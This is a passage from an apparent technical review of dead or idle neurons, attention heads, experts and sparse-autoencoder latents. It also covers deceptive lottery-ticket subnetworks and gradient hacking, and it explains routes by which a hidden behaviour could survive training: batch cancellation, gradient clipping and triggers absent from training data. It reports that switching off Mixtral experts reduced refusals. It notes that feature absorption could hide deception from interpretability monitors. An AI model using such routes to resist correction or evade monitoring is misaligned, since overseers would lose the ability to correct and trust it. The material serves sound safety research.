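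The same commenter also replied to this premise that harmless tickets might outnumber the deceptive one. Demski thought this could work if the mathematics supported it. Whether it works depends on what the harmless tickets do when the trigger appears. If 100 of them agree on a harmless response, a single deceptive ticket hardly matters. But if training never taught them anything about the trigger, their responses may be random and largely cancel. In a simple vote, 100 random choices between plus and minus one typically add up to only about 10 in either direction, so 20 deceptive tickets that vote the same way could outweigh them. No pruning experiment has measured such a vote. Adewuyi and colleagues show that there are many ways to adjust a pretrained model for a task, but they did not test whether the resulting models differ on unusual inputs.

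Another commenter argued that deception helps a network score well only once it is fairly competent, so training might remove a subnetwork that deceives badly before it gets better at it. Demski accepted that this could be true of some training methods, but pointed out that a safety proposal would then have to show that it is true of the method it uses.

Together, the experiments show that T′ exists and that easily trainable precursors exist early in training. They provide no evidence that T would turn such a precursor into the specific harmful behavior of T′. Ordinary training can produce bad behavior on unfamiliar inputs without a deceptive ticket, as it did in the cat and dog classifier that relied on brightness.

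### Can a subnetwork escape gradient descent?

In gradient hacking, part of a network influences its own gradients so that training preserves that part's goal instead of reducing the loss. A harmful subnetwork that could do this could prevent training from changing it. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that this is close to impossible when a network learns from a fixed set of examples.

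The main reason is that gradient descent adjusts every weight at once, according to its effect on the loss. Take a network whose output is h + g·m, where h is the correct answer, m is the output of a harmful subnetwork and g is the strength of its connection to the rest. The loss is ½(g·m)², so the gradients are

∂L/∂g = g·m² and ∂L/∂m = g²·m

If g and m both start at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step reduces each to 0.9 and the harmful contribution to 0.81. Training weakens both the subnetwork and its connection to the rest of the network. In a real network, training would also change the subnetwork's inputs and make later layers less sensitive to its output.

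Arranging a subnetwork so that weakening it would cause a huge error wouldn't protect it either. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights, so it would take the step anyway and then reduce the resulting error. Being useful earlier in training doesn't protect a subnetwork, because each update depends on what reduces the loss now. Optimizers with momentum average over recent gradients, but this carries over the direction of earlier updates and doesn't preserve a subnetwork for its past usefulness.

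Conjecture lists several ways real training departs from this ideal. Developers often cap the size of gradients, so a subnetwork with extremely large weights would take many steps to change. They average gradients over batches, so effects on different examples could cancel. Gradient descent makes slow progress where the loss surface is badly shaped, and some operations block gradients altogether. Developers could monitor most of these weak points, but Conjecture considers cancellation within batches hard to detect. The essay's author also tried to build small gradient hackers by hand and failed, but acknowledges that this is weak evidence.

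Others have suggested that redundancy could act as a shield. If two copies of a circuit can each produce the same behavior, changing one copy makes no difference, so neither should receive a gradient. There is a simple objection. Let C(f₁, f₂) be the combined output of the two copies, and suppose that both gradients are zero whenever the copies agree. If both copies then change together, with a common value x, the output changes by

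dC(x, x)/dx = ∂C/∂f₁ + ∂C/∂f₂ = 0

so the output stays the same whatever the two copies compute. Copies with this kind of complete protection cannot influence the network at all as long as they agree.

Two copies of a circuit can still be partly protected from gradient descent. If the output is the smaller of 1 and f₁ + f₂, and both copies equal 1, then removing either one has no effect, and both gradients are zero. This protection comes from the cap at 1 rather than from the second copy, since a single circuit of strength 2 would be just as safe. The protection is also temporary. If each copy's strength is a single weight, weight decay at the settings used earlier halves both in about 23,000 steps, which brings their sum down to the cap. Gradient descent can then remove the behavior if it raises the loss. It is unclear how this arrangement would arise, since gradient descent would not push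 two copies of a harmful circuit above the cap.

The case against gradient hacking is therefore strong, but it applies only to subnetworks that raise the loss on the training data. A hidden behavior whose trigger never appears in training has no effect on that loss, so it produces no gradient that would remove it. It can still fade, like any other unused circuit.

Conjecture acknowledges that reinforcement learning is another exception, because a model's outputs determine what it trains on next. A model that never tries an action generates no examples of it, so training cannot reward or punish that action. The tendency that causes the model to avoid the action could persist without any control over the gradients themselves.

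## Surveys of trained language models: how much capacity goes unused

Researchers can also look for unused capacity without pruning. They run a trained model on a large body of text and count the units that do little or nothing. The inactive share ranges from about 1 percent of all neurons in one model to more than 70 percent of the neurons in some layers of another. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as inactive and which text they used.

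### Silent neurons in ReLU models

ReLU models are the easiest to survey because an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They called a neuron dead if it never activated across a dataset of more than 20 million tokens, which included Wikipedia, online discussions, legal and medical text, mathematics and code. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of the neurons were dead. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Most developers have since replaced OPT's layer design with gated layers, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

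Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mostly with single words and short phrases. These are limited in number, so a wide layer can have a separate neuron for many of them. In the largest model they found 5,351 neurons that respond to just a few tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". A silent neuron could therefore be one that can never activate, or a detector for something that did not occur in the 20 million tokens. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their count which is the case. They also found neurons that activate only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of its content, and these would have seemed dead in a sample taken only from the middle of documents.

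The share of neurons that appear unused depends greatly on whether it is counted over one token or many, as a more recent study shows. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with ReLU gates and added a penalty on the average size of the activations. At the penalty they recommend, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer on the average token, or about half a percent. Its average score on seven benchmarks was 46.2 percent, against 46.4 percent for a conventional model. Over 30 percent of its neurons were dead, meaning inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens. Nearly 70 percent of the neurons therefore activated at least once during that step, although almost all were inactive on any given token.

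### What silence over a million tokens rules out

Suppose a neuron activates on a fraction q of all tokens. If the tokens are independent, the chance that it stays silent over N of them is

(1 − q)^N ≈ e^(−qN)

A neuron that activates on one token in a million has a 37 percent chance of looking dead in a test of a million tokens.

| The neuron activates on | Chance of silence over 1 million tokens | Chance of silence over 20 million tokens |
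|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 100,000 | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 1 token in 1 million | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 token in 10 million | 90% | 14% |
| 1 token in 100 million | 99% | 82% |
| 1 token in 1 billion | 99.9% | 98% |

If a neuron never activates in a sample of N tokens, we can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only activation rates above about 3/N. For 20 million tokens, that is one token in 6.7 million. A neuron just below that rate would still activate about 150,000 times in a training run of a trillion tokens, which could be plenty to learn from. Real text makes the problem worse because tokens come in documents, so a sample that misses a topic misses all the tokens about it. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that counts over a single batch often mark rare features as dead.

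These limits apply only to text like the sample. If a neuron responds only to a trigger that such text never contains, it will stay inactive however large the sample is.

Counts over very few inputs err in the other direction, making almost everything look idle. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B the same questions in ten languages. They called a neuron non-activated on a question if its output at the last token was zero or negative in every language. These neurons were the most common kind overall, but on a test of factual recall, fewer than 10 percent of them stayed inactive across all the questions.

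Surveys can also count neurons as unused when they are only unspecialized. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron by how much more active it was on a target task than on ordinary questions and conversation. They then deleted the lowest-scoring neurons, which were at least as active on the other text as on the task. Deleting just under 6 percent of the neurons in a code model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 62.8 to 47.6 percent. A similar deletion lowered the score of a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters by only about one percentage point. The small code model evidently needed many of its unspecialized neurons to write code.

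### Why neurons die under Muon

Counting dead neurons in gated layers requires thresholds. Dewulf and colleagues based theirs on an explanation of how neurons die under Muon, an optimizer that developers now use for models up to frontier scale.

Muon updates the weights of a layer together, as one matrix. Let M be the running average of the gradients, arranged with one row for each of m neurons and one column for each of n inputs. Any such matrix can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists the singular values, which are the strengths of M along n separate directions. Muon discards these strengths and updates the weights by

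W ← W − η UVᵀ

This gives every direction the same strength, but it doesn't do the same for every neuron. The size of neuron i's update depends on its row leverage

ℓ_i = ‖U_i‖²

which is the squared length of row i in UVᵀ. The leverages of all the neurons add up to n, so the average is n/m. In a square matrix of full rank, every row has a leverage of exactly 1 and no neuron can miss out. In a tall matrix, with more neurons than inputs, some rows can take nearly everything and leave others with almost nothing. The two matrices that feed a gated layer, W_gate and W_up, are usually tall in this arrangement.

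Dewulf and colleagues prove that

ℓ_i ≤ ‖M_i‖² / σ_n²

where ‖M_i‖ is the length of the neuron's own average gradient and σ_n is the smallest singular value. In words, a neuron gets a small update if its gradient is small compared with the weakest direction in the layer. Take three neurons with two inputs and average gradients of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0). Both singular values are about 1, so the third neuron's leverage is at most 0.0001, while the average is 0.67. Its update is a hundredth the size of the others'. Adam's rescaling would instead move the third neuron about as far as the other two.

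The bound is useful only if the weakest direction is reasonably strong. If the second neuron's gradient were (0, 0.01), σ_n would be 0.01 and the bound would be 1, which adds no information because leverage can never exceed 1.

Small updates can then sustain themselves. A neuron that learns slowly contributes little to the output, and Dewulf and colleagues suspect that this also weakens the gradient for its outgoing weights. The neuron's own gradient passes back through those weights, so it stays small too. In the models they trained with Muon, the leverages split into two groups, one near the average and one near zero. The neurons that fell furthest behind did so early and never recovered. As in the neural race, an early difference determines which units learn, but here the optimizer helps to preserve that difference.

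### Counting the dead in Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2

To look for the same pattern in other developers' models, Dewulf and colleagues froze the weights of two open models trained with Muon and collected gradients over many batches of text. They called a neuron dead if it met both of these conditions:

- Its leverage was below 1 percent of the average in both W_gate and W_up.
- Its typical activation was below 5 percent of the median for its layer.

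The researchers chose these thresholds because they picked out the dead neurons in the researchers' own models. Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters from Essential AI, had about 5,630 dead neurons out of 524,288, or 1.1 percent. Most were in the early layers, and beyond layer ten they made up less than 0.1 percent of each layer. Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model with 33 billion parameters, has a single ordinary feed-forward layer at the start. About 2,340 of that layer's 8,192 neurons were dead, or 28.6 percent. The researchers found no such group of dead neurons in the model's experts, as the theory predicts, because the experts are small enough that their matrices are wide rather than tall.

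More than 99 percent of the dead neurons in each model were dead on all the datasets, which included educational web pages, other web text, code and mathematics. These neurons are therefore unlikely to specialize in any one of those subjects, but some could still respond to something missing from every dataset, such as a rare script or a particular string of characters. Adding a fifth collection of ordinary text would hardly help to find them, because it would mostly contain the same kinds of input.

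The proposed mechanism is a better reason to think that these neurons contain little. A neuron that has received only tiny updates since early in training has had little opportunity to learn a response to anything, common or rare. But Dewulf and colleagues observed this history only in their own models. For Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2, they had the final weights but not the training data, and a neuron that has finished learning a stable feature can also have small gradients. They present the counts as preliminary.

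The size of a neuron's weights could show whether any input can activate it, which activations measured on sample text cannot. Most current models rescale the input to each feed-forward layer, which keeps its length below some limit R. A neuron's gate sum therefore cannot exceed R‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of its gate weights. If those weights and the corresponding ones in W_up have shrunk almost to zero, the neuron's activation stays near zero on every possible input. If they are of ordinary size, some input direction would activate the neuron, but it remains unknown whether any text produces that direction.

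### Repairing the imbalance

The simplest repair is to rescale the rows of UVᵀ to equal length after computing it. This distorts the update, because the columns of a tall UVᵀ are then no longer perpendicular and equal in length. Aurora, the optimizer that Dewulf and colleagues propose, alternates between equalizing the rows and recomputing UVᵀ to find an update in which every row has a squared length of n/m and the columns keep these properties. Both repairs eliminated dead neurons in their experiments.

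It is less clear how much the revived neurons contribute. At 1.1 billion parameters, the model trained with Aurora averaged 57.2 percent on eight benchmarks, compared with 56.0 percent for Muon. Nearly all of that difference came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which Aurora scored 9.1 points higher.

Zhang and Lin (2026), in *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon*, tested NorMuon, an earlier row-scaling method, on different parts of a 1.38-billion-parameter model. Applying it only to the attention matrices barely changed the test loss (2.357, against 2.359 for Muon). Applying it only to the matrices that feed the feed-forward neurons lowered the loss to 2.345, nearly as far as applying it everywhere. This fits the idea that the problem is in the feed-forward layers. But Zhang and Lin also proved that, in the worst case, row scaling can slow training by a factor proportional to the number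 of rows. On an artificial problem with 512 rows, Muon reduced the loss by 5.7 orders of magnitude and NorMuon by only 4.1. So balanced updates are not always better, and a lower loss does not prove that revived neurons were the cause.

### Attention heads that are idle on some inputs

An attention head can be inactive in several ways, and the choice of measure changes the count. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* compares 12 measures on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The traditional one averages the attention that each of the N tokens in a text pays to the first token, and calls the head inactive if

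(1/N) Σ_i A_(i,0) > τ

where A_(i,0) is the attention from token i to the first token and τ is a threshold. Another looks at the head's output h_i at each token and calls the head inactive if

(1/N) Σ_i ‖h_i‖ < τ

The version that worked best for most models divides this average by the average for all heads in the same layer.

To check the measures, the researchers set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and tested the models on MMLU. Using the best new measure for each model, they could zero out 12.2 percent of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original. The figure ranged from 5.8 percent in one Qwen model to 20.6 percent in one OLMo model. Measuring attention to the first token identified only 4.6 percent on average, missing most of the heads the models could do without.

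The procedure chooses which heads to silence separately for each input, so the 12 percent can include a head on one question and not on the next. The thresholds are also generous. Selecting 15 percent of the heads in one OLMo model on MMLU required a τ of 0.457, which counts a head as inactive if its output is less than about 46 percent of the layer's average. Many of these heads contribute something, but too little to change the answers on a multiple-choice exam. Other tasks may depend on them, just as verbatim recitation depended on GPT-2-XL heads that were unnecessary for Wikipedia text.

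Heads can also fall idle because of the way attention is trained. Guo and colleagues studied this with a one-layer transformer and an artificial language of 64 characters. Each of 61 characters was followed by a character drawn from fixed probabilities that depended only on the current one. Each of the other three, called triggers, was followed by a copy of the character before it. The feed-forward layer learned the probabilities, and the only attention head learned to copy. At the 61 non-trigger characters, the head attended to the start of the text and contributed almost nothing.

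Two effects reinforce each other. When the head has nothing useful to add, training shifts its attention to the token with the smallest value vector, since that token does the least harm. The more attention that token gets, the harder training pushes its value vector toward zero. Guo and colleagues found the same sequence in training checkpoints of OLMo-7B. On a short test sentence, the heads in layer 24 soon put more than 90 percent of their attention on such tokens, whose value vectors kept shrinking as training continued.

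Ordinary training therefore produces heads that work only under certain conditions, provided this lowers the loss on the training data. The Llama 2 head that is dormant on Wikipedia text but needed for code is an unusually clear example. Guo and colleagues report that many other heads in the model also switch between active and dormant, though often under conditions that are harder to describe. In Rnj-1, by contrast, almost the same set of neurons stayed dead when the dataset changed.

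### How routers concentrate work in a few experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, competition is part of the design. A router gives each expert a score for every token, and only the experts with the highest scores process that token. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI, has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and uses two per token. The layer's output is

y = Σ_i p_i E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and the weights p_i come from a softmax over the two highest scores.

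A small early difference in the scores can grow. Suppose the router chooses experts A and B with weights p and 1 − p. The learning signal that reaches expert A is proportional to p, while the push on A's score s_A is

−∂L/∂s_A = p(1 − p) · (−∂L/∂y) · (E_A(x) − E_B(x))

so the score rises whenever shifting the output from B's answer toward A's would lower the loss. If p is 0.6, A gets one and a half times as much signal as B from the same token. It tends to improve faster, which raises its score and gives it an even larger share. Since unchosen experts learn nothing from a token, an expert with slightly low scores at the start may remain almost untrained.

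Developers counter this by adding a balancing term to the loss. In the widely used version from the Switch Transformer, an early Google model that sends each token to one expert, the term is

L_balance = α N Σ_i f_i P_i

Here N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, P_i is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α is a small constant such as 0.01. The term equals α if all experts receive equal shares of the tokens and αN if one expert receives them all. Because f_i is computed by counting tokens, it has no gradient, and training acts only through P_i. The slope with respect to P_i is αN f_i, so the router's probabilities for the busiest experts are pushed down most strongly. But the term balances the load over a batch of mixed text, so an expert can process its full share of the training data and still be idle on any one subject or language.

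### Recent measurements of expert use

Routing in finished models is still uneven. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that experts can process very different numbers of tokens, which makes an expert with little traffic look specialized by chance. The study therefore compares each expert with a simulated one that receives random tokens. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) measures the imbalance by entropy,

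H = −Σ_i f_i log₂ f_i

which reaches its maximum of 7 bits when all 128 experts in a layer are equally busy. Even in well-balanced layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the entropy was only about 71 to 79 percent of the maximum. That is as concentrated as if 31 to 46 experts shared all the work equally. Entropy alone can't show whether the remaining experts do nothing or merely less than the others, though the researchers conclude that some of them have a negligible load. Nemotron-3-Nano, which they also tested, spread its tokens more evenly overall.

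Which experts look idle depends heavily on the input. *MobileMoE* (2026) found different sets of dormant experts on code, mathematics and general knowledge. More experts became active as the model went from pretraining to supervised fine-tuning, so an expert that was dormant after pretraining could still become active later. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found that languages with little training data rely more on experts that no other language uses, especially in early and late layers. A survey that used only English text would count those experts as idle.

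The same concentration appears among the neurons within experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected the neurons associated with a subject and found most of them in a minority of the experts, while many experts contained few or none.

If harmful requests ran through a few rarely used experts, a developer could monitor or remove those experts. Siddiky (2026) looked for such experts in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* by comparing ten harmless prompts with ten harmful ones. Mixtral has 256 experts across all its layers. The busiest 176 handled 80 percent of the routing on harmless prompts, and the busiest 174 handled the same share on harmful ones. If the load were perfectly even, that share would take 205 experts. By Siddiky's criteria, 216 experts served both kinds of prompt about equally,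 22 favored harmless prompts and 18 favored harmful ones.

These categories are rough. An expert counts as shared if its portion of a layer's routing differs by less than 5 percentage points between the two groups of prompts, but the average portion is only 12.5 percent, so even a shared expert can be used considerably more for one group than the other. With ten prompts per group, some apparent differences may also reflect the wording of particular prompts.

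Siddiky also switched off the five experts that most favored harmless prompts and gave the model 100 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 24 to 14. Eighteen answers changed from refusal to compliance and eight changed the other way, a split that chance could plausibly produce. A second set of five, chosen by how strongly the router's weights for each expert affected the loss, gave a clearer result, with 15 changes toward compliance and three toward refusal. Even then, 19 of the original 34 refusals remained. The model's tendency to refuse therefore depends partly on particular experts, but neither set controls it. Without a comparison that switches off five random experts, it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to these experts and how much comes from damaging the model.

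## Sparse dictionaries: why some learned features die and what that hides

Surveys of neurons, heads and experts count a network's built-in parts, but superposition spreads features across many of those parts. To find the features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries, called latents, compete for roles as the SAE trains, and many die. Dead latents are part of the researchers' tool and are easy to confuse with dead neurons in the language model.

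### How latents compete for places

An SAE takes the activations x that a language model produces at one layer for one token, and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder turns x into a longer list z, with one number for each latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, which is a column of W_dec, by its number in z and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss

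‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces x. The second, the L1 penalty, penalizes every active latent, so most latents stay at zero on any given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of this kind on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). The largest had 34 million latents, but fewer than 300 were active on the average token. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

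Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a fixed number of places:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

The numbers inside the outer brackets are the latents' pre-activations. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and four latents have pre-activations of 3.1, 2.4, 2.3 and 0.5. The third is only 0.1 below the second, but it outputs zero, as does the fourth. Neither contributes to x̂, so neither gets a gradient from this token. A latent that is never among the k largest never learns, much like an expert that the router never chooses.

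### Death rates and remedies

Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share rose steeply with the size of the dictionary:

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | about 65% | 12 million |

As with silent neurons, some of these latents may activate rarely instead of being dead, because a sample of this size cannot rule out activation rates below about one token in 3.3 million.

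Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent of latents die when they took no countermeasures. With two changes, only 7 percent died in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. One change was to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the same direction it writes. The other was an auxiliary loss, which *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) writes as

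L_aux = ‖e − ê‖², with e = x − x̂

Here e is the reconstruction error that the living latents leave, and ê approximates e using only the dead latents with the largest pre-activations. Training adds this loss to the main loss with a small weight. Dead latents therefore get a gradient without having to compete with living ones for selection, and they shift toward representing what the dictionary does not yet capture.

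An older remedy, resampling, periodically replaces the weights of dead latents with new ones that point toward inputs the dictionary reconstructs badly.

More recent dictionaries still need such measures. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained dictionaries of 9,216 latents on text embeddings from a Gemini model. The share of latents that died fell from 29 percent with 64 places per input to 14 percent with 128 and 4 percent with 256, as one would expect if latents die by losing the competition for places. With 64 places, adding the auxiliary loss cut the share to 0.4 percent, although the result varied widely across three training runs.

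### Latents that are dead before training starts

The auxiliary loss works better on some models than on others. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used identical settings on many models and found almost no dead latents for GPT-2 but 72 percent for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. They trace the difference to the average activation, μ.

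At the start of training the biases are zero, so the pre-activation of a latent with encoder weights w is

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input, and only the second depends on the input's content. Suppose one dimension of x is always about 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that dimension gets about +10 from it on every input, so it is always active. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and never activates.

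The severity of the problem depends on the ratio of mean to spread,

g = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. With random starting weights, the fixed part varies from latent to latent g times as much as the variable part varies from input to input. Over 100,000 inputs, the variable part can be expected to reach about C = 4.26 of its standard deviations. Under ReLU, a latent is therefore dead if its fixed part lies further below zero than that, which is C/g on the fixed part's own scale. If Φ(a) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a, the dead share is

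Φ(−C/g)

Under TopK, a latent has to rank among the k highest of n latents, and getting above zero is not enough. When g is large, nearly the same latents win on every input, so the bar hardly moves. It sits t standard deviations above the middle of the fixed parts, where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n), and the dead share is about

Φ(t − C/g)

When g = 5, k = 64 and n = 8,192, C/g is 0.85 and t is 2.42. The dead share is then Φ(−0.85), or about 20 percent, under ReLU and Φ(1.57), or about 94 percent, under TopK. As g grows, the ReLU share approaches 50 percent because half of all random directions point away from the mean. The TopK share approaches 99.2 percent because the 64 latents most closely aligned with the mean eventually fill every place.

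Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 model-layer combinations, covering language, vision, proteins and genomes. The ratio g had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents dead under ReLU at the start and 0.89 with the share dead under TopK. The agreement is more convincing because they fitted no parameters to the data, but a rank correlation measures only how well the formulas order the layers. The ReLU formula predicts slightly too many dead latents on some layers. Real activations can be more extreme than a normal distribution would predict, and a single extreme input can activate a latent that the formula counts as dead.

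### Why revival is slow, and what centering does

Like a dead neuron, a dead latent can revive only if something else changes. In artificial data with g = 20, latents that had lost the competition for places revived within about 200,000 training steps, as the activations of the living latents fell. Latents stuck below zero need the bias b to move toward μ and cancel the fixed part. After 2 million steps, the bias had covered about 90 percent of that distance. With g at 30 or more, it had covered only 50 to 70 percent, and 75 to 90 percent of the latents were still dead. When the bias was frozen, the latents stuck below zero never revived.

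The bias learns slowly partly because it competes with the living latents. Their weights multiply large inputs, so small weight changes can reproduce the mean, while the bias itself has to move all the way to the mean. Once the latents account for the mean, little error remains to update the bias. The paths of a deep linear network compete in the same way.

The standard auxiliary loss cannot solve this problem, because it also passes the dead latents through a ReLU, which sets any latent below zero to zero and so gives it no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that the loss mainly keeps more latents from falling below zero while the ranking shifts. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces that ReLU with a leaky version, which lets a small signal through for negative values. In a test on artificial data, this change gave a gradient to latents that had received none.

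The researchers remove this cause by centering, which means starting the bias at the average activation instead of zero. This cancels the fixed part of the activations before training begins. The share of latents dead at the start fell from 98 percent to under 5 percent for AlphaFold3, and from 83 percent to almost none for ESM3, another protein model. The living latents also became more useful. In ESM3, a centered dictionary with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one four times as large captured 73.

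Centering was not enough for Evo1, a genome model in which four of 4,096 directions contain 99 percent of the variation in activations. The few latents that happened to align with those directions filled all the active slots, and 73 percent of latents were still dead at the start. Rescaling the activations to give every direction equal variance solved this.

This account explains protein and vision models better than it explains language models. Simon and colleagues could train a dictionary without dead latents for every language model in their main comparison. The ReLU formula also does not include the number of latents, so it cannot explain why the share of dead latents for Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 2 to 65 percent as the dictionaries grew. All three dictionaries were for the same layer, so g was the same. Simon and colleagues note that large learning rates and strong sparsity penalties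 can also kill initially healthy latents. Another possibility is that the extra latents had only rare features left to learn and saw too few examples of them.

### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary with no dead latents can still misrepresent the model, because live latents also compete over which of them responds to an input. The mildest result is splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature among several narrower latents. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. These latents are still easy to interpret, but they use up capacity that could have gone to features the dictionary lacks.

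Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but inactive on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent did, but it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent was on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed that component from the "short" latent, switching the latent off no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

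The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the model's activation on the word "short" is their sum. Two separate latents would each need an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reproduce the sum with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Under TopK, the single latent takes up one of the k active slots instead of two.

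Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which the specific feature never occurs without the general one. In an artificial test with four known features, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared in exactly that pair. Absorption also appeared in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds of published ones.

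Absorption is more dangerous than an obvious gap for someone looking for hidden behavior. A latent that seems to track deception could fail to activate on one kind of deception because a more specific latent activates instead. Someone monitoring only the general latent would then see nothing unusual.

### Hedging between correlated features

Absorption occurs when both features have latents. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, that latent can mix in part of the other feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a dictionary with a single latent on inputs containing two perpendicular features. Feature 1 was present in a quarter of the inputs, and feature 2 was present in a fifth of those and no others. Ideally, the latent would have represented only feature 1, but it also included about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1.

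The reconstruction loss explains the amount. Let the latent point at an angle θ from feature 1 toward feature 2. Feature 1 occurs alone on 20 percent of inputs and together with feature 2 on 5 percent, so the latent captures on average

0.20 cos²θ + 0.05 (cos θ + sin θ)²

of the squared activation. This is largest when tan 2θ = 0.5, or θ = 13.3 degrees, where the latent contains 0.24 times as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. It then captures 0.262, compared with 0.25 for a pure latent. Imperfectly reconstructing two features costs less than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other. If two features tend to avoid each other, the latent picks up a negative amount of the missing one instead.

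Larger dictionaries reduce hedging but worsen absorption, so no choice of size avoids both. In tests on language models, hedging persisted even in the largest dictionaries tested, which had 65,536 latents. Because of hedging, a rare feature without its own latent may leave small traces in the latents of related features. Those traces would be hard to recognize because each one looks like noise in a latent for something else.

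### How common a concept must be to win a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary. To learn why only some concepts got a latent, they checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Frequency in the training text mattered most. A concept had a 50 percent chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. With 12 million living latents, that threshold is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need about a billion living latents for the same chance.

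Because the dictionaries and Claude were trained on very similar text, this result can't establish whether a concept lacks a latent because it appeared too rarely in the dictionary's training text or because the model represents it weakly. The boroughs support the first explanation, since the model had clearly learned about the ones without latents.

A simple model of capacity makes the same prediction. If a feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, giving it a latent lowers the average error in proportion to p, so a limited dictionary lowers its error most by covering the most frequent features first. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) notes that some features may form a continuous range instead of a single direction, and a dictionary can keep lowering its error by covering that range with more and more latents. The next latent for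 a common range can then lower the error more than the first latent for a rare feature. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, because the rest of its latents went to a single common feature. It is unclear how often language models contain ranges that take up so many latents.

### Dictionaries tested on known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so researchers also test dictionaries on artificial activations built from known features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) combined 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies like those expected in language. They recommend dictionaries of 4,096 latents, since real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They scored each latent from 0 to 1 by F1, which combines how often its feature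 is present when the latent is active with what share of the feature's occurrences it detects. The best type of dictionary reached about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on labeled examples of the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.97. The activations therefore contained the information, but the dictionaries failed to isolate it even though the data met every assumption behind their design.

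Sparse dictionaries can recover rare features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used the same artificial data but gave the dictionary as many latents as there were features. Its method reached an F1 of 0.95 on the least frequent quarter of the features and left almost no latents dead. But the rarest features in this benchmark have a probability of 5 in 10,000, which is 500,000 times the frequency of a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

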